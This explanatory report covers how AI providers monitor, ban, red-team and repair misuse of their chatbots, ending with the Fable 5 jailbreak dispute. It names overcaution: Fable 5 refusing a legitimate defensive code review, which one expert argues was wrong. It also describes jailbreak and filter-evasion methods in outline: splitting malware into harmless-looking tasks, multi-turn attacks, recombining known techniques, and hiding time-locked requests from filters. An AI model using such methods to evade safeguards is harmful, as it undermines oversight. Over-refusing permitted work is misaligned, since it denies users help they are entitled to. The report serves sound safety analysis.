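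Nobody can read every conversation behind these counts, but a language model can summarize each one in a sentence and group similar summaries. Suppose the summaries show that one account requested login pages in the names of 35 different banks. Any one of those pages could pass for ordinary web design, but together they look like preparation for fraud. A reviewer should still read some of the original text before banning anyone, because a summary can leave out an innocent explanation, such as a contract to test those banks' security.

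Summaries can also protect privacy if they omit names and appear only when enough accounts have done the same thing. With a minimum of 50 accounts, for example, a reviewer could see that many people ask about tax fraud without learning who they are. The same minimum would hide a lone attacker, so these summaries suit research into general trends better than enforcement.

Human reviewers can use information that a classifier was never trained to use. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with all the related exchanges. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic still investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

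The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and informed the authorities and other affected AI labs. If the company had blocked the request and not looked into it further, it would probably have missed the platform.

Most suspicious patterns turn out to be less serious. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so banning accounts for their institutional connections alone would have treated harmless and dangerous work alike.

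The provider can respond to a confirmed violation with a warning, a restriction or a ban, and may also refer the case to an outside authority. US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house. It made 12,614 of them after matching files with known abuse material, and 2,018 after a classifier identified material that did not match known files. Anthropic and OpenAI say they share information about other misuse where they consider it appropriate.

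### What the providers' figures count

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The 2024 figure below comes from its *Platform Security* (2025), and the others come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January and July 2026 updates to that report.

| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
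| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The total number of banned accounts rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason, so the increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or more fake accounts. A reseller's throwaway account counts the same as the account of someone seeking help with a weapon. An operator who is banned ten times, opening a new account after each ban, adds ten to the total.

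Anthropic closely studies very few of the accounts it bans. In one analysis, it examined 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those for which it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. By comparison, it issued 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 alone.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network may have a handful of accounts or hundreds, so this total can't be compared with Anthropic's. Google (2026) also describes disabling accounts associated with malicious activity and strengthening Gemini against misuse.

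Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The person's program always requested batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, an average of only three or four per account. The repeated format was therefore much easier to notice across the accounts than within one of them. Anthropic banned the accounts and, because it expected the operator to return, built detectors for this behaviour.

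OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that wrote social media posts about American technology policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces some of the posts to X, where they attracted little attention. X had evidence that OpenAI's own logs lacked. Sometimes another company also provides the first clue. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a group of scammers in Cambodia.

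### Training on observed attempts

When a provider finds a new kind of jailbreak in its traffic, it can train the next version of its classifier on those attempts. Staff first remove requests that were flagged by mistake and label the rest. A language model can then write variations of them, as in the original training, so that the classifier learns more than one wording. Before deploying the new version, the provider needs to check that it doesn't block too many harmless requests.

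The labelling matters because a classifier trained on its own unchecked flags would learn to repeat its false positives. Complaints from users help identify these mistakes. Anthropic collects reports of mistaken flags through a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps and an appeal form for API requests, and uses them to adjust its classifiers.

Retraining can work very well against a technique the provider has already seen. It did with the jailbreak reported against Fable 5, but it also increased false positives. GuardrailAgent also improved quickly as it added observed attacks to its library.

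There is less evidence about techniques the provider hasn't seen. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked the great majority of test attempts that used techniques missing from their training data, but people later found a way past them. All three results come from tests on recorded or known attacks, so they don't show how well a classifier trained on this month's real attempts would stop next month's, after attackers have noticed the change.

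In one of Anthropic's biology cases from real use, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher used only two of the weaker Claude models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. The safeguards limited the help the researcher received but did not end the project.

In another case, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the research concerned weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The difficulty was deciding what to permit, which more training examples would not have solved. Anthropic concluded that it also needs information about the user and the institution.

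### When account action falls short

An investigation can take weeks, and the user may get what they want before it ends. A Claude subscriber in Mali, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban stopped the subscriber from developing it further with Claude, but the finished system runs on local computers with another model. In Yemen, a group that used Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket, apparently unsuccessfully, before Anthropic banned its accounts.

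A provider therefore can't replace immediate blocking with later review. Review is more useful against misuse that takes many steps, since the provider may discover it early enough to prevent the later steps.

Splitting up the work makes early discovery less likely. One Iranian user divided a malware project into harmless-looking web development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. Reviewers can use an account's history to connect those sessions, but this user had also spread the work across 16 separate organisations on Claude.

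No single provider has the full history if the user also switches companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and may involve different models at different stages. The virus research platform had a feature that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic might see only the harmless part of a project, while the competitor would see the sensitive requests without the earlier conversations that explained them.

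Bans deter people only if new accounts are hard to get. Otherwise, a banned user can return immediately under another name, and their count of blocked requests restarts from zero unless the provider can link the new account to the old one. Batch-level monitoring therefore depends on sign-up checks and account linking as much as on the software that looks for patterns.

The operator of the virus research platform regained access within days of the bans. Within weeks, they were developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through partners that didn't retain data. Anthropic learned more about the operation by watching this renewed activity, but the research continued. OpenAI also found in 2025 that a probably Russian influence operation it had already disrupted was using ChatGPT again, this time to write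 prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

### How long providers remember

Keeping records longer helps a provider notice slow or scattered misuse, but it also means storing more private conversations that staff, hackers or courts might obtain. The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and OpenAI's *Your data*.

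| Data | Usual maximum |
|---|---|
| Consumer chat on Claude after the user deletes it | 30 days |
| Consumer chat on Claude flagged as a violation | 2 years |
| Safety classification scores for a flagged Claude chat | 7 years |
| Anthropic API requests and answers | 30 days |
| OpenAI API logs for detecting abuse | 30 days |

Both companies allow longer retention in some cases, such as when the law requires it. Because conversations are normally kept for up to two years and scores for up to seven, a score can remain after the conversation it describes has been deleted. If Anthropic used a five-year-old score against someone, both sides might be unable to check whether the original flag was correct.

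Some businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers after processing them. Classifiers can still block individual requests, but the provider can't compare the requests later.

Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement ruled this out for Fable 5 at launch, on every platform that offered the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the requirement with the example of an attacker who submits the same prompt hundreds of times with small changes, in the hope that one gets through. It adds that espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. Staff can't read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and the reviewers can't alter the log of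 their access.

Many customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its internal use of them. On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to phase in from the fall.

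According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for Fable 5 and its successors, including Fable 5.2, so the headline on Willing's article overstates the change. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without this retention for their own internal applications, and some products built on Claude may offer the same option to their business customers. Since the virus research platform reached Claude through zero-retention partners, it matters a lot how carefully Anthropic and those partners choose whom to exempt.

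Under the new system, a customer can store the records in its own cloud account. Automated monitors look for patterns over time, and the customer's staff review the flags, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains. This should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would be much weaker if the customer were responsible for the misuse, although Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to exempt customers.

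OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns without letting OpenAI's staff read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the system gives OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected violation. OpenAI can then decide whether to act, even if the customer would prefer to ignore the problem. But staff can't tell from a label such as "cyber misuse, high severity" whether the monitor has mistaken a security test for an attack.

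OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's exemption for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people review it. OpenAI tells the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to legitimate businesses, though the notice could also warn a dishonest customer.

### Appeals

A user Anthropic has banned can still log in to fill out an appeal form, delete the account or export data, though the company may limit the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, its members can request a review. Anthropic warns that its replies are currently slower than normal.

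In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans in that period. In the second half of 2024, it received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, equal to about 4% of appeals and 0.1% of bans. These percentages are approximate because some appeals probably concerned bans from an earlier period.

The true share of mistaken bans could be considerably higher than 0.4%, since some people with a good case will give up on appealing and use another chatbot. But some dishonest users may have won their appeals. If every reversal was correct, 42,000 accounts in six months is a large number of mistakes, and their owners had to do without the service while they waited.

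Appeals are more awkward for customers whose conversations OpenAI can't read. They can investigate an alert in their own records and choose what to share with OpenAI. To prove that a flag was wrong, they may have to show OpenAI conversations they had arranged to keep private.

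## How well the layers hold against attackers who adapt

To find out how hard a provider's safeguards are to beat, somebody has to attack them and change approach after each failure, because the number of accounts the provider bans doesn't show this. The results depend heavily on who attacks, how long they keep trying and what counts as a success.

### What each kind of test misses

A fixed test set is easy to run and repeat, but its attacks don't change in response to the defence. To measure how much this matters for AI agents, Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios, with the attacker seeing each response before trying again. Only 0–1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, but 8.3–19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds.

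Repetition alone could explain part of that increase, since a 1% chance of success per attempt grows to about 14% over 15 independent attempts. Either way, a test that stops after one attempt understates how often a persistent attacker can succeed.

Test results also depend on which attacker models are used. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. Averages can hide weaknesses in specific scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded at similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario the rates were 60% and 7%.

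Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Most of the 12 were designed to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and none was a chatbot provider's complete set of layers. The result doesn't show how often someone would beat a live service, but it gives strong reason to distrust a near-zero figure from a test with a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

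A public contest brings in more ideas than a small research team is likely to have. Nasr and colleagues ran one with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time, since one success among hundreds of people was enough. A contest therefore shows what the best entrant can do, not how likely a typical person is to succeed. Contestants can also usually keep trying after being blocked, whereas a provider might ban a user who did so.

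In paid red-teaming, the provider chooses the questions and the rewards. Anthropic's bounties reached $35,000 and depended on how many questions a jailbreak got the model to answer. Someone who would need months to find a jailbreak might not bother for that amount. The programme can also attract people who mainly want free access to the model, so Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries. This rule is sensible, but a different cut-off would change the query count and therefore the reported success rate.

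Expert testers may find weaknesses that none of these methods reveals, especially if they know how the defence works and have their own tools. Their results are harder to generalise, because a few people's skill and luck can determine whether a test takes an hour or a week. None of these tests can prove that a defence is secure, only that a particular attempt failed to break it.

### How testers grade an answer

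A model can agree to a prohibited request and then give an answer too vague to be useful, so testers need to judge how much harmful detail the answer contains. Anthropic first collects answers to each test question from a model without safeguards. A language model uses these to write a rubric listing the key pieces of information a detailed answer would include. Further calls to a language model then check how many of those pieces the jailbroken answer provides.

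An answer passes if it gets at least half the score of the model without safeguards. If that model scored 16, the jailbroken answer would need 8. In the later campaigns, an answer that reached 75% of that model's score, or 12 in this example, counted as a "strong pass" and increased the bounty by 5%.

Sharma and colleagues also told the grader to consider whether an answer used technical terms in the right context and gave concrete steps. The grader had to examine the whole answer, and an incomplete answer could still pass if it made significant progress.

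Automatic grading can judge far more answers than experts could read, but it can pass an answer that has most of the expected details and a mistake that makes it useless. It can also fail an answer that supplies the one step a knowledgeable attacker was missing. The grader is itself a language model, so an attack can sometimes fool it as well as the safeguards. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

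Testers also disagree about how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as serious. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five, and separately counted attacks that worked on all eight. The research nonprofit FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A jailbreak that worked on seven of the eight questions would meet FAR.AI's standard but would not be included in Anthropic's count of attacks that worked on all eight.

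### Anthropic's four systems

Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack four versions of its classifiers, from the original pair to the production system that combines a probe with a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues published the counts and rates in this table, but the ranges in the last column are an added calculation.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% range |
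|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Cascade with a probe (production) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The production system's rate is little more than a quarter of the oldest system's, but it rests on a single vulnerability. The range shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with that result. If red-teamers find vulnerabilities independently and would find m of them on average in a campaign of this size, the chance that they find one or none is

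e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m)

The chance of finding at most one falls to 2.5% when m is about 5.57. Dividing that by 198 thousand queries gives the top of the range, about 0.028 per thousand queries. The chance of finding at least one is 2.5% when m is about 0.025, so the bottom of the range is about 0.0001. The oldest system's measured rate, 0.0187, is well inside the range.

If nothing had improved since the oldest system, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. They would still find one or none about 12% of the time, so the result could be due to luck.

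The evidence that the newer systems are better is stronger when all three are combined. Red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in them in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. If all four systems were equally hard to break, a difference at least this large in favour of the newer ones would occur by chance only about 4.5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably better as a group, but there is too little data to rank them against one another.

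These calculations understate the uncertainty. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the queries are not independent. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions and rubrics, and offered access that didn't use up credits. The samples probably made it easier to find a jailbreak that would pass. Free access may have encouraged people to send more queries, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the system were no harder to break.

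Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against either cascade. The production system's single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery against any of the other systems but slightly less than the 33-hour average for the cascade of text classifiers.

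The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for that earlier cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. These discoveries are not in the table. The production system's clean record on universal jailbreaks also comes from the bounty programme, so it doesn't prove that none exist.

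### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of government-led tests, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken models gave answers about as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards.

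The institute compared how long it took to break two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

The comparison shows what a determined provider can achieve, but it covers only two systems, and biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, puts the time needed to break safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Whoever runs such a model can switch off its outside classifiers, and the developer can't repair copies already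 downloaded.

More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. In data from a public attack contest, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attacks. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes stronger protection mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing it.

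FAR.AI published a newer comparison in July 2026. Its researchers broke known jailbreak techniques into basic parts and used software to recombine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts, then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend on a random search to find one universal jailbreak (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The lowest cost was $24, for cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5. FAR.AI points out that other developers already use defences against all the successful techniques.

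The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because FAR.AI had no successes from which to calculate an average. The lack of successes doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

This is consistent with the institute's finding that every system could be broken, because FAR.AI mainly measured how far someone could get by recombining known techniques, while the institute's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and warns that a skilled person can do much better than a random search. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

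Weaker safeguards at some providers limit how much good the strongest ones can do, since an attacker who fails with one chatbot can try another. But even temporary protection can be valuable, because it gives governments and companies time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it cheaply.

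### Cisco's tests of longer conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compares single prompts with attacks that develop over several turns. Working at Cisco, the researchers tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against six of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
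|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

A good score on single prompts did not reliably predict a good score on multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose ninefold when the attacker could continue the conversation. Turning on reasoning halved Grok's multi-turn failure rate, so a customer who turns it off to save time or money could unknowingly make the model much easier to attack.

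Nova 2 Lite did far better in the longer conversations, as did the other two Nova models, even though extra turns give an attacker more chances. The two sets of attacks probably tested partly different weaknesses, so not all of the change between the columns comes from the extra turns.

These figures are weak evidence about the classifiers that providers put around their models. Conley and Chang aimed to measure the models' own behaviour, not that of products with content filters and custom instructions. They used the models through APIs and do not report whether the providers ran classifiers there. Many of the prompts also concerned subjects that a weapons classifier isn't meant to block. Single prompts succeeded most often when the request was for hate speech, profanity or specialised advice.

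The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users succeed. The multi-turn figures count individual attacks. Each conversation contained almost five attacks on average, so the chance that at least one of them worked could be higher than the percentages in the table.

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Its 15 models, five companies and success rates of 8% to 88% match the May results, so it is probably another account of the same tests, not separate evidence that the attacks beat the finished products with all their filters on.

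### An automated attack on deployed classifiers

The automated attack that led UK AISI to recommend batch-level monitoring in February 2026 found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. In more than 3,700 hours of earlier red-teaming, people had managed only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's system.

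UK AISI took months to develop the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. UK AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries. The institute withheld the code and some technical details, although other experts may eventually work them out.

The accounts used against OpenAI were exempt from bans, but UK AISI expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. The attack needed more than 650,000 queries against each company's system, and many of them set off the classifiers. If half of 660,000 queries were flagged and the provider banned each account after 50 flags, the attacker would use up 6,600 accounts before finishing.

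The test shows that the classifiers could be beaten, but not that an outsider could have done it unnoticed. Account bans are only a partial defence, because the largest reseller networks have had more than enough accounts for such an attack. The provider would also need to recognise that the accounts were working on the same attack.

Anthropic and OpenAI learned of the results before publication, and both have since developed measures against this particular attack. UK AISI is still working with them to test and improve these measures and has not published results.

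### A theoretical limit on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives several mathematical proofs that certain kinds of filter cannot always succeed. The main theorem concerns filters that judge a request before the model answers. For some language models, an attacker can write requests that produce harmful answers but that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent requests.

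The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for the remainder when a very large power of r is divided by n:

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, and t controls how long the puzzle takes. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times, each time dividing by n and keeping only the remainder. Cryptographers believe no other method is much faster, even with many computers working in parallel.

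The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut. Suppose r is 2, n is 77 (7 × 11) and t is 10. Squaring r ten times modulo n gives 16. Someone who knows the primes can instead calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, divide 2¹⁰ by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and find the same answer from 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut saves little work here, but an enormous amount when t is large.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the solution to a puzzle unlocks it, then hides the result in the wording of an ordinary-looking message. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and recover the request. A filter that uses much less computing time can't solve it, so it can't tell the message from an ordinary one.

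The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles really are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe.
- Innocent messages vary enough for an attacker to hide information in the choice of words.
- The filter is much faster than the model and cannot examine the model's internal workings.
- The model looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions inside.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because Ball and colleagues built a special model for the proof. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that theoretical weaknesses sometimes become practical ones. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed artificial until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

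They defend the assumption about speed by pointing out that a provider with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. This argument is less convincing for a chatbot provider, which might run a second large model on the few requests that a lightweight detector flags. Two further theorems cover slower filters, but they apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or published key.

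A separate theorem covers filters that judge the request and the answer together, as an exchange classifier does. It applies even to filters that use more computation than the model, but it also assumes that harm can be extremely difficult to recognise in the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They accept that when harmful answers are easy to recognise, a filter for them is easy to build. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to this easy case, so an exchange classifier could block them even if the request had been hidden perfectly.

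Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. This is right if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model and attack. Their result doesn't rule out a filter that stops nearly all the attacks people actually try on a particular chatbot. It also doesn't rule out probes, which use the model's internal activity, although the theorems don't show that a probe would catch what a text filter missed. A provider can also ban an attacker whose earlier attempts it detected.

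The gap in ability that the proof relies on also exists in practice. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or encoding that its weaker monitor can't. A provider that upgrades its chatbot may therefore have to upgrade the monitor too, even if the old one works as well as before.

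## Judging and repairing a reported jailbreak: the Fable 5 case

When someone reports a jailbreak of a live model, the provider has to judge how serious it is and decide what to change. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

### From release to suspension and back

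On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing. Both use the same underlying model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the company had worked with the government to test Fable 5 and had the government's approval to release it.

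Shortly after the launch, someone known for jailbreaking AI models under the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safety layer. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots as evidence and claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak.

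The government acted on a different finding. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Other companies had warned about jailbreaks too, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, Anthropic says they never told it why.

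On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. From then on, the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it. Reuters, which saw the letter, reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

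Two weeks later, the government allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

Lutnick attached conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the specific terms are not public and that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

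### The government's reasons and the objections

The government had some reason to be cautious. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards prevent the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. If the technique had unlocked those abilities, anyone who learned it, including a foreign intelligence service, could have used them immediately. Officials may not have known on June 12 how much the technique could unlock.

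However, a rule based on nationality was a strange response to that danger. If Anthropic had been able to apply the rule as written, an American criminal could have kept using the same technique. The rule also took Mythos 5 away from the security teams the model was meant for.

Its legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the act's power over emerging technologies. Other experts questioned whether the act applied, because customers normally use an AI model remotely and the export regulations do not cover remote access. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress described the action as an apparently significant new use of export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler,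 the department's undersecretary for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

Some people also suspected the government's motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the controls. The earlier dispute makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so it was worried about other companies' powerful models too.

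More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They were in a good position to judge how much defenders needed the models, but few if any had read Amazon's report, so their letter is not much evidence about the technique. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance.

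### What the parties meant by a jailbreak

Anthropic's spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the company's core safeguards and give meaningful help with a task such as developing biological weapons or carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. According to Anthropic, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all large language models. Getting the model to continue after a refusal does not switch off the classifiers.

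Anthropic also examined Pliny's examples. It concluded that some of the answers contained only general, publicly available information and that Fable 5 had not written the rest. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, may have written those, but Anthropic did not say so.

Under a broader definition like NIST's, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions is a jailbreak even if the answer is useless to a criminal. Pliny could therefore have jailbroken Fable 5 in this sense while Anthropic was right that its classifiers had held. Outsiders could not tell whether the classifiers had held, because a person chooses which screenshots to publish and only Anthropic could check them against its records. The company says a wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. But if it used the classifiers to choose which conversations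 to review, it could have missed the cases they failed to flag.

The dispute over Amazon's report was similar. Government officials told Anthropic they believed there was a way around a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from identifying vulnerabilities. It mattered to them that the model had produced material the safeguard should have blocked. Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*) and asked what an attacker would gain from it.

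To find out, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, says there was no bypass. Anthropic had privately shared the report with her, and in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* she writes that she seemed to be the only outside expert to have read it. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 declined to review the code for security problems but helped with ordinary defensive work on it,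 and the researchers did several further steps by hand. Moussouris argues that defenders need this help. If she is right, Fable 5 was wrong to refuse the review, and its later help was not a mistake.

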